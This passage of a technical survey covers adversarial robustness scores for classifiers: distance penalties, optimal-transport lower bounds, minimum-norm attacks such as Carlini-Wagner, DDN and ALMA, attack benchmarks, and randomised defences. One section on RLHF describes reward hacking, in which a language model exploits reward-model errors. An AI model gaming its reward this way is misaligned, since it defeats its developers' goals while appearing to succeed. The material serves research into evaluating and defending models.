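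For example, suppose each input is a number whose true class is "high" if it is above 0 and "low" otherwise. The table gives the penalised scores of three classifiers on inputs at −1, 0.5 and 2, with λ = 0.5. The first has its threshold at 0, so it is always right. The second has its threshold at 1, so it is wrong on inputs between 0 and 1. The third always outputs "low".

| An attack succeeds if the label for x′ differs from | Threshold at 0 | Threshold at 1 | Always "low" |
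|---|---|---|---|
| the prediction for x | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0 |
| the true label of x | 0.417 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| the true label of x′ | 0 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

If an attack succeeds whenever it changes the prediction, the first two classifiers tie, even though the second misclassifies the input at 0.5. The constant classifier gets a perfect score because no attack can change its prediction.

The true label of x gives a more sensible order, but the classifier that is always right still scores 0.417. For example, the attacker can move the input at 0.5 down to 0, where the classifier correctly answers "low" but is marked wrong because the original label was "high". Only the last definition gives this classifier a score of zero. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, point out the same difference under a hard budget.

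The last definition also gives the classifier with its threshold at 1 its worst score. The attacker has to move the input at −1 by 2 to change the prediction, but only by just over 1 to reach the interval where the classifier is wrong.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the last definition for general use, but it requires knowing the true label of every x′ the attacker might try. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls a perturbation relevant if it changes the true class and irrelevant otherwise. Liu prefers to work with the original label because the true class of an altered input is usually unavailable.

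Judging x′ by its own label doesn't make a low score easy to achieve either. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs that are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and measured distance by the number of bits flipped. They proved that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, an attacker needs to flip only about 1.17√n bits on average to reach an error. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips. Since each input is worth at least 1 − λρ to the attacker, the penalised score is at least 1 − 117λ. With a break-even distance of 1,000 flips, or a tenth of the string, the score is at least 0.88. Random strings are very unlike photographs, though, and Diochnos and colleagues say results of this kind don't yet cover images.

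### When a useless classifier wins

The main objection to a small λ is that it rewards attacks that turn an input into a real member of the other class. In a simple example, two equally common classes are each concentrated at a single point, the two points are a distance D apart, and success is still judged by the original label.

A classifier with its boundary midway between the points classifies every unaltered input correctly. Each point is D/2 from the boundary, so the score is 1 − λD/2, or zero if λ is at least 2/D. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, like the filter that marks all mail as spam, scores 0.5 at every λ.

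The midway boundary scores better than the constant classifier only when 1 − λD/2 is below 0.5, that is, when D is greater than the break-even distance 1/λ. If D is 3, the midway boundary scores 0.25 at λ = 0.5 but 0.625 at λ = 0.25, where the constant classifier's 0.5 is better. Putting the boundary somewhere else between the points doesn't help at λ = 0.25, because moving it away from one class brings it closer to the other by the same amount.

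When 1/λ is greater than D, the attacker can move an input all the way onto the other class's point and still gain more than the distance penalty takes away. Any classifier that labels both points correctly will then give the moved input the "wrong" label, so the attack succeeds without exploiting a flaw in the midway classifier.

Pydi and Jog describe a similar jump for a hard budget. If two equally common classes have normal distributions with the same spread, the best classifier puts a boundary between them until ε reaches half the distance between their means. Beyond that, it is constant. In the two-point example, the constant classifier is also best under a hard budget from D/2 onwards. But the penalised score averages over all smaller budgets, so the constant classifier doesn't become best under that score until 1/λ exceeds D.

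How serious this objection is depends on what the attacker wants. If a spammer rewrites an advertisement until it is a genuine newsletter, it no longer advertises anything, so we shouldn't count the move as a success. Nor should we count replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. But a thief who makes a stolen-card payment look exactly like an honest one still gets the money. The payment's true label is still fraud, and a high score correctly shows that the features can't separate fraud from honest payments at that λ.

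One remedy is to forbid moves that change the true label. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2023) observes that an attacker with a large hard budget can use real data points from other classes as adversarial examples. It adds a second limit that keeps each altered input inside the original input's Voronoi cell, the region closer to that input than to any other data point. In the two-point example, no input could then cross the midpoint, so the midway boundary would be safe at any budget.

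Under this rule, the most robust classifier on the training data is the one that copies the label of the nearest training example. This removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness on those data, but largely because the rule itself uses the nearest example as a guide to the true label. For photographs, the nearest image in pixel distance often belongs to a different class.

### Lower bounds from optimal transport

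Another response is to calculate the part of the score that no classifier could avoid. Suppose an image of a cat and an image of a dog are within 2ε of each other. Under a hard budget of ε, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong.

Pydi and Jog turn this into an exact formula for two equally common classes. Pair every example of one class with an example of the other, and let D_ε be the smallest possible share of pairs that are more than 2ε apart. The lowest robust error of any classifier is then

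½(1 − D_ε).

If 100 cat images are paired one-to-one with 100 dog images and at most 30 pairs can be within 2ε, D_ε is 0.7 and the bound is 0.15, so the attacker can force at least 30 errors among the 200 images. Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, which means moving one distribution onto another with the least total effort.

The argument also works with a distance penalty. If the attacker moves two inputs that are D apart to the same point, the two moves add up to at least D and cause at least one error. The attacker's average score over the two inputs is therefore at least (1 − λD)/2, if that is above zero. The table compares this bound with the two classifiers above for D = 3.

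| λ | Break-even distance | Midway boundary | Constant classifier | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

A classifier can reach the bound if it chooses its answers at random and the attacker can't predict the draw. At λ = 0.25, it should give each of the two points its correct label with probability 0.875, and the probability of giving that label should fall linearly to 0.125 at the other point. Moving an input one unit toward the other point then raises the chance of an error by 0.25 but adds a distance penalty of 0.25, so the attacker gains nothing by moving it. At this λ, the constant classifier does better than the midway boundary but much worse than this randomised classifier.

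The bound can also show that λ is too small. In this example, it is above zero exactly when 1/λ exceeds D. A bound well above zero means that the attacker can gain by bringing inputs from different classes together, and that part of every classifier's score does not depend on the classifier.

The calculation gets much harder with more than two classes, because the attacker can bring together one input from each of several classes and the classifier can be right about only one of them. Penka (2024) points out in *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* that ten classes with 100 examples each have more than 10²⁰ possible groups.

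In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) deal with this by ignoring groups that contain more than a chosen number of classes. Leaving groups out can only lower the result, so the result is still a valid lower bound. They tested their algorithms on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They state the problem as error minus a penalty for changing the data, but that penalty is zero up to ε and infinite beyond it, which is again a hard budget.

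Penka's method allows other penalties, and the paper works out the case of squared distance. It relies on the fact that under a hard budget an optimal attack needs no more groups than there are data points. The algorithm keeps a small collection of groups and repeatedly tries to improve it by adding, exchanging or removing a group. Penka applied it to artificial data with ten heavily overlapping classes and to 30 classes of CIFAR-100. In both cases, ignoring the larger groups would have made the bound much too low.

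*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory from errors to other losses, including cross-entropy, which most networks are trained on. One of its penalties is distance divided by a constant τ, which is the linear penalty with λ = 1/τ. In experiments in simple settings, it gives tighter bounds for cross-entropy than the earlier theory could give.

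On real images, the bounds are often zero at the budgets that researchers use. Pydi and Jog calculated them for classes 3 and 5 of four datasets, which are cats and dogs in CIFAR-10's standard numbering. The CIFAR-10 bound was still zero at an L∞ budget of 40/255, five times the usual one, which means that no cat in the sample was within 80/255 of a dog. With the usual break-even distance of 8/255, an attacker therefore can't gain by turning one into the other, and overlapping classes in the data don't explain the errors that trained networks make at that distance. Pydi and Jog warn that the bound for all possible photographs may be higher, because a finite sample leaves gaps between the classes that other images would fill.

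To allow for this, they also added random noise to the images. With the strongest noise, the bound for CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 3 was 0.25. The standard deviation of that noise in every colour value was half the average distance between whole images of the two classes, which would swamp any photograph. Even without an attack, the lowest possible error on two normal distributions whose centres are two standard deviations apart is 16%. The 0.25 is therefore weak evidence about recognisable images.

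### Learned perceptual distances

The bounds show when λ is too small for a given distance, but a better distance might avoid the problem. Ideally, the distance would make harmless changes short and changes to the true class long. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) illustrate how far the usual norms are from this by altering a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L∞ length of 240/255. The photograph still recognisably shows a rose hip after random noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth change turns it into a picture of something else.

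Learned perceptual distances compare a neural network's responses to the two images, rather than the images' pixels. One of the best is DreamSim, which its developers tuned on many human judgements about which images look alike. Slightly blurring a photograph changes many pixels but barely changes the network's responses, so the distance is small.

The main weakness is that the distance is the output of a neural network. Muthukumar and colleagues note that all such distances are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. This is a particular problem for a penalised score, because the attacker searches every possible x′ for the largest value of success minus penalty. If an obvious change to the image produces a very small perceptual distance, the best attack will use it, and the classifier will get a worse score because of an error in the distance.

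These distances also need large pretrained networks and human judgements of similarity. It is unclear what those judgements would be for network traffic or medical measurements.

### Projected displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a distance that depends on the other classes instead. For each input x, they call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true class. Let u be an unsafe direction of length 1, and let g(x, u) be how far the input can go in that direction before its class changes. The projected displacement of a change δ is the largest value, over all unsafe directions, of

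max(0, δ·u) / g(x, u).

The numerator is how far δ moves the input in the direction u. Dividing by g(x, u) gives this as a fraction of the distance to the class change. If a cat becomes a dog after a move of 10 in some direction, a move of 5 in that direction has a displacement of at least 0.5. A move at right angles to every unsafe direction has zero displacement, whatever its length.

This answers the objection about real members of other classes, at least in theory. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a classifier that is always right is robust to every change with a displacement of up to 1. Its penalised score is therefore zero whenever λ is 1 or more, even if success depends on the original label. The unit of distance also has a natural meaning, since the true class may change at 1. We would still have to avoid a small λ. In the two-point example, if the true class changes halfway,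 the midway boundary is at a displacement of 1 and scores 1 − λ, so the constant classifier does better once λ falls below 0.5.

In practice, nobody knows exactly where the true class changes. Muthukumar and colleagues estimate this from the training data, using 50 representative images from each class. They define the unsafe directions at x as those pointing towards the representatives of all the other classes, and assume the class changes halfway to each representative.

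Projected displacement was tested on ImageNet with 150 harmless corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, applied to 5,000 images each. The differences between images of different classes served as the class-changing changes. Under L∞, many harmless corruptions were as large as these differences, so no limit could separate the two. Projected displacement and DreamSim both allowed a limit that excluded the class-changing differences and included most of the harmless corruptions, and projected displacement did so without a pretrained network.

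They then re-evaluated six models from RobustBench with an L∞ limit of 16/255, with and without an additional limit on projected displacement.

| Model | Robust accuracy, L∞ limit only | Robust accuracy, both limits |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

XCiT-L12 is last under L∞ alone but overtakes ViT-S-ConvStem when both limits apply. Robust accuracy was bound to rise for every model, since a second limit can only reduce the attacker's options. Some of the rise may also come from a weaker attack, because Muthukumar and colleagues ran a standard L∞ attack and then adjusted its result to meet the second limit. They acknowledge that an attack designed for the new measure would often find more errors.

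They also tried a version that counts only the pixels of the main object, and another that gives more weight to moves towards similar classes. Neither changed any model's accuracy by more than one percentage point.

The estimated version has a serious gap when used in a penalised score, because some large moves carry no penalty. With 1,000 classes and 50 representatives each, every image has 49,950 unsafe directions. An image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so at least 100,000 independent directions are at right angles to all the unsafe ones. An attacker could move in those directions without penalty, as far as the range of pixel values allows. The measure therefore needs a second limit or penalty on ordinary distance, like the L∞ limit in the experiment.

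### Divergence from a reference model

A penalty of the same form appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train a language model to get high rewards from it. The language model can learn to produce outputs that the reward model mistakenly overrates. To limit this, developers commonly subtract a coefficient times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Here reward replaces attack success and divergence replaces distance. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If very large errors are rare enough (light-tailed), loosening the penalty lets the best-scoring models become as useful as we like. If they are more common (heavy-tailed),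 some models can get arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the reference model. For example, raising the probability of one output from one in a million to 1% adds only about 0.08 to the divergence, but if the reward model overrates that output by 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10. Kwa and colleagues measured reward models whose errors appeared to be light-tailed, but they warn that heavy tails are common in real-world data and that future sources of reward may have them.

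## Estimating the score with real attacks

For a large neural network, the distances used to compute the penalised score have to come from attacks. If an attack misses a shorter evasion, the estimated score is too low and the classifier looks more robust than it is.

### Upper and lower bounds

Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that even deciding whether a ReLU network makes an error within a given distance of an input is NP-complete. Their proof builds a network that computes a logical formula, so finding an evasion means finding values that make the formula true. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary networks may be easier. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that exact methods work only for small networks of certain kinds.

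If an attack succeeds at distance d and a certificate rules out any error within a radius r, then ρ(x) is between r and d. The attacker's value falls as ρ grows, and therefore

max(0, 1 − λd) ≤ v(x) ≤ max(0, 1 − λr).

Suppose we had no formula for the toy spam filter. For message C, an attack found an evasion at distance 0.9, and a certificate ruled out any evasion within 0.6. At λ = 0.5, the message's value is then between 0.55 and 0.7. The true distance is 0.8, so the true value is 0.6. At λ = 2, the break-even distance is 0.5, which is inside the certified radius, so the value is exactly zero and a better attack couldn't change it.

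The value falls by at most λ per unit of distance, so an attack that overshoots by d − ρ understates the value by at most λ(d − ρ). Attacks therefore understate V(λ), the average over inputs, by at most λ times the average error in distance. Errors beyond the break-even distance 1/λ don't affect the value, so we can replace any distance above 1/λ with 1/λ before averaging. This also keeps the bound finite when an attack finds no adversarial example.

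Marro and Lombardi compared the distances found by a pool of seven attacks with the exact distances, using small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack distances were on average 2.04% to 4.65% too long. If every distance were 4.65% too long, the score would be too low by less than 0.047 at any λ. This is because the error at each input is at most 4.65% of λρ, and λρ is below 1 for every input worth attacking.

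The estimate can be much further off when an attack fails outright. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. An evaluation with those attacks would have put the penalised score at most 0.005 above the clean error. Carlini and Wagner then found evasions for every image they tried (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016).

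Certificates also have problems. In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) combined attacks with CLEVER, which samples a network's gradients around an input to estimate a radius within which the label can't change. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the mean attack distance under L2 was 1.78, more than four times the mean CLEVER radius of 0.40. Yet on 13.88% of the images the CLEVER radius was longer than the attack distance, which is impossible for a true lower bound. For another of their networks, under L∞, even the mean CLEVER radius (0.0128) was longer than the mean attack distance (0.0102).

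CLEVER is a statistical estimate with no guarantee, so it can't give an upper bound on V. Randomized smoothing gives guaranteed radii, up to a small chance of sampling error, but they apply to the smoothed classifier, not the underlying network.

### The penalty inside an attack

Many attacks subtract or add a distance penalty of their own, and it is easy to confuse their coefficient with λ. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for a small change δ that would give an image x a chosen wrong label. They minimised

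c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ),

where the loss is low when the network gives the chosen label, and they searched over values of c. Their description asks for the smallest c that succeeds. However, c multiplies the distance here, so it is the largest successful c that should give the shortest move.

Carlini and Wagner put the constant on the other term and minimised

‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ).

The function f is positive until the network gives the chosen label and zero afterwards. In the best of the seven versions tested, f is the amount by which the highest competing output exceeds the output for the chosen label, both measured before the network converts its outputs to probabilities. On MNIST, with randomly chosen wrong labels, attacks using this version found evasions at an average L2 distance of 3.47. Attacks using a version based on cross-entropy averaged 4.35, so the choice of f alone could make the same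 network look 25% more robust.

Dividing the objective by c and reversing its sign gives −f − ‖δ‖/c, which is graded success minus a distance penalty with coefficient 1/c. If c is too small, the attack stays near the original image and fails. If c is too large, the distance term has little effect on the first steps, which follow the steepest decrease in f, and the attack finds an evasion further away than necessary. In Carlini and Wagner's test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found more distant evasions.

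They therefore used a binary search for the smallest c that works on each image:

1. Choose a value of c and run gradient descent on the objective.
2. If the result has the chosen label, try a smaller c. If it doesn't, try a larger one.
3. Repeat, and keep the closest evasion found.

To compare the seven functions, they ran 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. For 70% of images, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best found at any c, and for 98% the distance was within 30% of the best.

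c is a search parameter, tuned separately for each input and then discarded, whereas the λ in a penalised score describes the attacker and has to be the same for every input. The search produces a distance d for each input, and we can use those distances to calculate the score at any λ without running the attack again.

### Why one constant doesn't suit every input

The toy filter shows what c depends on. The L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack penalises squared distance, and we can use the filter's own result as f while it is positive. The filter's weights have length 5, so moving a message a distance r straight towards the boundary lowers the result from 5ρ to 5(ρ − r). The attack minimises

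r² + 5c(ρ − r),

which is lowest at r = 2.5c, or at the boundary if that comes first. To reach the boundary, c has to be at least 0.4ρ. That is 0.08 for message B, 0.56 for message D and 7.2 for message E.

If the filter multiplied all its outputs by 10, these constants would be a tenth as large, but messages would be no easier to get through. The best c therefore depends on both the distance to the boundary and the steepness of the classifier's output. A score that used the same c for every input would have the same problem with rescaled confidence as any other graded score.

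In real networks the variation is much greater. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues recorded the best constant that Carlini and Wagner's attack found for each MNIST image (*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, 2018). The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. The attack often needed higher constants for adversarially trained networks, as we would expect if their boundaries are further away.

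### Attacks that avoid the search

Rony and colleagues removed the penalty. Their attack, DDN, keeps the altered image on a sphere around the original. At each step it moves the image in the direction that most increases the network's loss, then pulls it back onto the sphere. The sphere shrinks by a small percentage if the network was already wrong and grows if it was right. The image moves back and forth across the boundary in smaller and smaller steps.

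A minimum-norm attack looks for the shortest evasion, instead of the worst one within a fixed distance. One such attack, DDN, took under 10 minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took over 35 hours and found longer evasions.

DDN relies on the simple geometry of a sphere, so it doesn't carry over to every distance. A penalty works with any distance that has a gradient, including learned perceptual distances. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) kept the penalty but updated its weight at every step. Their attack, ALMA, raises the weight on misclassification while the network still classifies the input correctly and lowers it once the network is wrong, so a single run replaces the binary search.

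Changing the weight at every step made it jump about, so it was smoothed with a moving average. On one MNIST digit, smoothing cut the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71, which raised the digit's penalised value at λ = 0.5 from zero to 0.145.

### Measuring the attacks

New attacks are usually published with evidence that they beat older ones, but the comparisons differ in their networks, code and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on the same networks with the same limit on queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. For each input, it used the length of the shortest evasion found by any of the attacks as a stand-in for ρ(x).

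They define an attack's optimality from areas under robust-accuracy curves. Since the penalised score is also an area, we can rewrite their definition as

optimality = (V_attack − R(0)) / (V_best − R(0)).

V_attack is the score estimated from that attack alone, and V_best is the score estimated from the shortest evasions. Both use a break-even distance equal to the budget at which the best attacks leave no input correctly classified. An optimality of 90% means the attack finds 90% of the known increase in the score above the clean error.

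The benchmark covered 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD did consistently better than the other attacks. The implementation mattered as much as the algorithm. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because the libraries differed in details such as the loss function and the number of restarts.

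For a network with a clean error of 0.1 and a best-known score of 0.6, those two figures would give estimated scores of 0.55 and 0.23. Someone who tested one defence with the first library and another with the second could easily rank the defences in the wrong order.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

No single attack is best on every input, so it makes sense to run several on each input and keep the successful adversarial example closest to the original. AutoAttack combines four attacks but tests only one perturbation budget at a time, so we would have to run it at many budgets to estimate a penalised score.

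Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of attacks that measure distances directly. They started with seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, ALMA and a version of APGD they adapted to look for the shortest evasion. A greedy algorithm then divided a total number of queries among the attacks. At each step, it gave more queries to whichever attack would raise average optimality the most per extra query. They chose the ensembles using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network.

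The table gives the average optimality on those 13 networks. The AutoAttack column averages their published results for the individual networks.

| Distance | AutoAttack | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries | Networks where the larger ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

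Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curves from runs at ten budgets, so interpolation may account for a little of the difference. At the single budgets that leaderboards use, the ensembles did less well. The larger one matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks under L2 but on only five under L∞, where the networks' robust accuracy was on average 0.2 percentage points higher with the ensemble than with AutoAttack. The largest gain under L2 was on an ImageNet network, whose robust accuracy was 20.3% with AutoAttack and 15.5% with the ensemble.

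If the best-known score is 0.5 above the clean error, an optimality of 99.6% means the ensemble falls 0.002 short of it. The random error from the choice of test images can be larger, with a standard error of up to 0.016 for 1,000 images.

But optimality measures only the gap to the other attacks in the pool. If they all fail on the same defence, each can have a high optimality while the true score is much worse. A new attack may later show that the defence is weak, as happened with one randomised method. Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles don't faithfully evaluate networks that hide their gradients or contain steps that have no gradient, because all seven of their attacks follow gradients.

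The same limitation applies to their suggested shortcut for comparing defences. Extra queries can only shorten the distances, so a network's estimated robustness can only fall. If a new defence looks worse after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, they reject it without further testing. In their example, this saves two thirds of the computation. It is a sensible way to screen defences, but it doesn't prove the ranking, because a stronger attack could lower the estimate for the established defence. To prove that the new defence has the worse score at some λ, we would need a certificate for the established one.

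### How to report the score

1. **State the distance and what counts as success.** Give the norm, the range of the data, the shape of the penalty and the label that defines an error.

2. **Find a distance for every input.** Count clean errors as zero. For the rest, run several minimum-norm attacks and keep the shortest evasion. Check that the classifier still errs after rounding to valid values, since Carlini and Wagner's attack treats pixels as continuous and rounding can undo a success. If every attack fails on an input, its estimated value is zero, but it stays in the average. Siedel and colleagues plotted such images at the largest distance found for any other image, which is not an upper bound on ρ(x).

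3. **Give V over a range of λ.** Print the break-even distances beside the coefficients, and include the usual hard budget for the dataset as one of them. Choose the range before looking at the results.

4. **Report the clean error separately.** In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on MNIST, a heavily regularised linear classifier needed an average change of 0.14 per pixel before it failed on every training image, and a small neural network needed only 0.058. But the linear classifier was already wrong on 21.2% of those images, and the network on none. If the attack distances are close to the true ones, the network has the better score at large λ and the linear classifier at small λ.

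5. **Name the attacks and their computation.** Give the library, its version, the loss function, the restarts and the queries per input, and show the score at two or more query limits. If it is still rising, the attacks need more time. Liang and colleagues found that the default limits in AutoAttack mostly stopped two of its attacks too early, and that the number of steps needed varied from image to image.

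6. **Add an upper bound if there is one.** Guaranteed radii turn the estimate into a bracket. Give the number of test inputs as well, so that readers can judge the sampling error.

Suppose attacks on the five spam messages find evasions at distances of 0, 0.25, 0.9 and 1.4 but fail on message E, while certificates give radii of 0, 0.1, 0.6, 1 and 5. The clean error is 0.2. The rest of the report would look like this, with the exact scores added for comparison.

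| λ | Break-even distance (L2) | V from attacks | V from certificates | Exact V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.370 | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.630 | 0.560 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.749 | 0.866 | 0.752 |

The bracket is widest at λ = 0.1, mainly because of message E. The failed attack gives E a value of zero, but its certified radius of 5 is half the break-even distance, so its value could be as high as 0.5.

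## Whether any classifier is best against a penalised attacker

Pinot and colleagues treat the choice of classifier as a game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker responds by choosing where to move each input. The attacker tries to maximise the share of errors minus λ times a penalty, and the defender tries to minimise the same quantity. The penalty is either the average distance moved (the norm penalty) or the share of inputs moved (the mass penalty). A hard budget ε also limits how far each input can move.

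A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, a classifier and an attack, where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. "Pure" means that neither side chooses at random. Some games have no pure Nash equilibrium. Suppose the defender can choose between two spam filters and the attacker between two attacks, and the table gives the attacker's success minus the penalty for each combination.

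| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| First filter | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Second filter | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The attacker prefers X against the first filter, but the defender prefers the second filter against X. The attacker then switches to Y, against which the first filter is better. Dalvi and colleagues saw a similar cycle in 2004, when their spam filter and its adversary took turns responding to each other.

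### Why the boundary never settles

Pinot and colleagues prove that their game has no pure equilibrium for any λ between 0 and 1, under either penalty. Their Theorem 1 covers two classes and assumes that both occur everywhere in the input space, even if only rarely.

1. The attacker moves every correctly classified cat within ε of the boundary onto the boundary or across it. This empties a strip on the cat side of all its cats.
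2. The dogs in the strip stay where they are. The classifier already calls them cats, so moving them would only add to the penalty.
3. The strip now contains only dogs, so the defender would do better to label it "dog".

The classifier is therefore never the best response to the best attack on it, which completes the proof. Relabelling the strip gives the attacker new targets, because it moves the boundary to the strip's far edge. Cats just beyond that edge used to be out of reach and are now within ε of an error.

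Step 2 depends on the penalty. If moves carry no penalty, the attacker can shift every cat and dog by ε towards the other class. With two identical bell curves whose centres are more than 2ε apart, the best boundary is still midway between them, and neither the attacker nor the classifier can do better by changing.

The proof also works without the hard budget. With a linear penalty alone, the strip has width 1/λ, and the same steps work for any positive λ. But the proof does need a boundary. If cats are more likely than dogs at every point, a classifier that always answers "cat" is in equilibrium with an attacker who does nothing. The theorem as stated does not exclude this case.

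### A lowest score without an equilibrium

Pinot and colleagues conclude that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack, and that adversarial training will never achieve a perfect defence. A most robust classifier can still exist. In the table, the first filter's worst case is 0.5, lower than the second's 0.6, even though the game has no equilibrium.

V(λ) is a worst case of this kind, so we can still use it to compare classifiers. Any finite list of classifiers has at least one with the lowest V(λ). It is harder to determine whether one exists among all possible classifiers. Bungert and colleagues proved that some classifier attains the lowest robust error under a hard budget, and Theorem 1 doesn't rule out a similar result for the penalised score.

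Without an equilibrium, the outcome depends on who commits first. If the attacker commits first, its best choice is X, which guarantees it only 0.3. If the defender commits first, the attacker gets at least 0.5. In V(λ) the defender commits first, which suits a filter that spammers can study after its release. Pinot and colleagues infer that an attack built to work on every classifier is always weaker than one tailored to a particular classifier, which holds as long as both sides have a best choice.

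### Mixing two classifiers

The defender can do better than 0.5 by tossing a coin for each message to decide which filter to use. Attacks X and Y then each score 0.4 on average. This works even if the attacker knows the odds, as long as they don't know the result of the toss.

Pinot and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that this kind of mixing always helps in their game. The first classifier can be any classifier with a boundary. The second is the best response to the best attack on the first, and it relabels the strip. Under the mass penalty, the mixture has a strictly lower worst-case score than the first classifier alone, provided it uses the first classifier with a probability α that is below 1 and above both λ and 1 − λ.

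The table shows the attacker's value for each group of inputs when λ = 0.5 and α = 0.75.

| Inputs | First classifier alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs in the strip | 1 | 0.75 |
| Dogs the attacker moves into the strip | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cats in the strip | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cats just beyond the strip | 0 | 0 |

The mixture gets dogs in the strip right a quarter of the time, which accounts for the improvement in the first two rows. Cats in the strip score no worse, because the attacker still does best to move them across the old boundary. The attacker could now move cats from just beyond the strip into it, but the attack would succeed only a quarter of the time and incur a penalty of 0.5, so it isn't worthwhile.

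The penalty matters most in the last row. If λ is 0.01, α has to be above 0.99 to make such attacks unprofitable, and no input's value can fall by more than 0.01. With no penalty, no α satisfies the condition.

The paper's supplement gives a similar result for the norm penalty. The second classifier relabels only the part of the strip at least δ from its far edge, so an attack on a cat beyond the strip has to move it by at least δ. The probability α must exceed both 1 − λδ and λ(ε − δ). With ε = 1, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, α must exceed 0.75.

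Pinot and colleagues also give a toy example with a few points of each class, in which 8 attacks succeed against the original boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents 5 of these attacks but allows 4 new ones, leaving 7. With a half-and-half mixture, 6 of the original 8 attacks succeed only half the time, and 3 new attacks also succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5.

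By the same arithmetic, however, always using the second classifier would stop those 6 attacks completely and allow the 3 new ones completely, leaving only 5. The count includes no penalty, so it doesn't illustrate why the theorem is true.

Mixing also gives less protection against an attacker who can try again. If an evasion works half the time, a spammer who sends the message ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one copy through.

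### The trained mixture and its refutation

Pinot and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method, Boosted Adversarial Training. It adversarially trains one network, attacks the training images against that network, and then trains a second network normally on the attacked images. The mixture in their main results used the first network 80% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of about 8/255, they reported an accuracy of 0.55 under attack, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 0.80 and 0.83 respectively. Part of the gain came from the choice of network, since the first network in the mixture had an accuracy of 0.46 under attack by itself.

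Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the attack behind these figures was too weak. The attack was a version of PGD that follows the gradient of the average loss over the two networks. For linear classifiers, they proved that this amounts to attacking a third classifier that may not be in the mixture.

For example, suppose an input is at (0, 0) and the L2 budget is 1.2. One classifier errs when the first coordinate reaches 1, and the other errs when the second does. An attacker who follows the average gradient ends at (0.85, 0.85), where both classifiers are still right. Moving straight along either axis instead fools one classifier and succeeds half the time.

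Their own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. It adds a step towards each one's boundary and keeps the step if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks for three of the five network designs they tested.

| Network | Single network, PGD | Mixture, adapted PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
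| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
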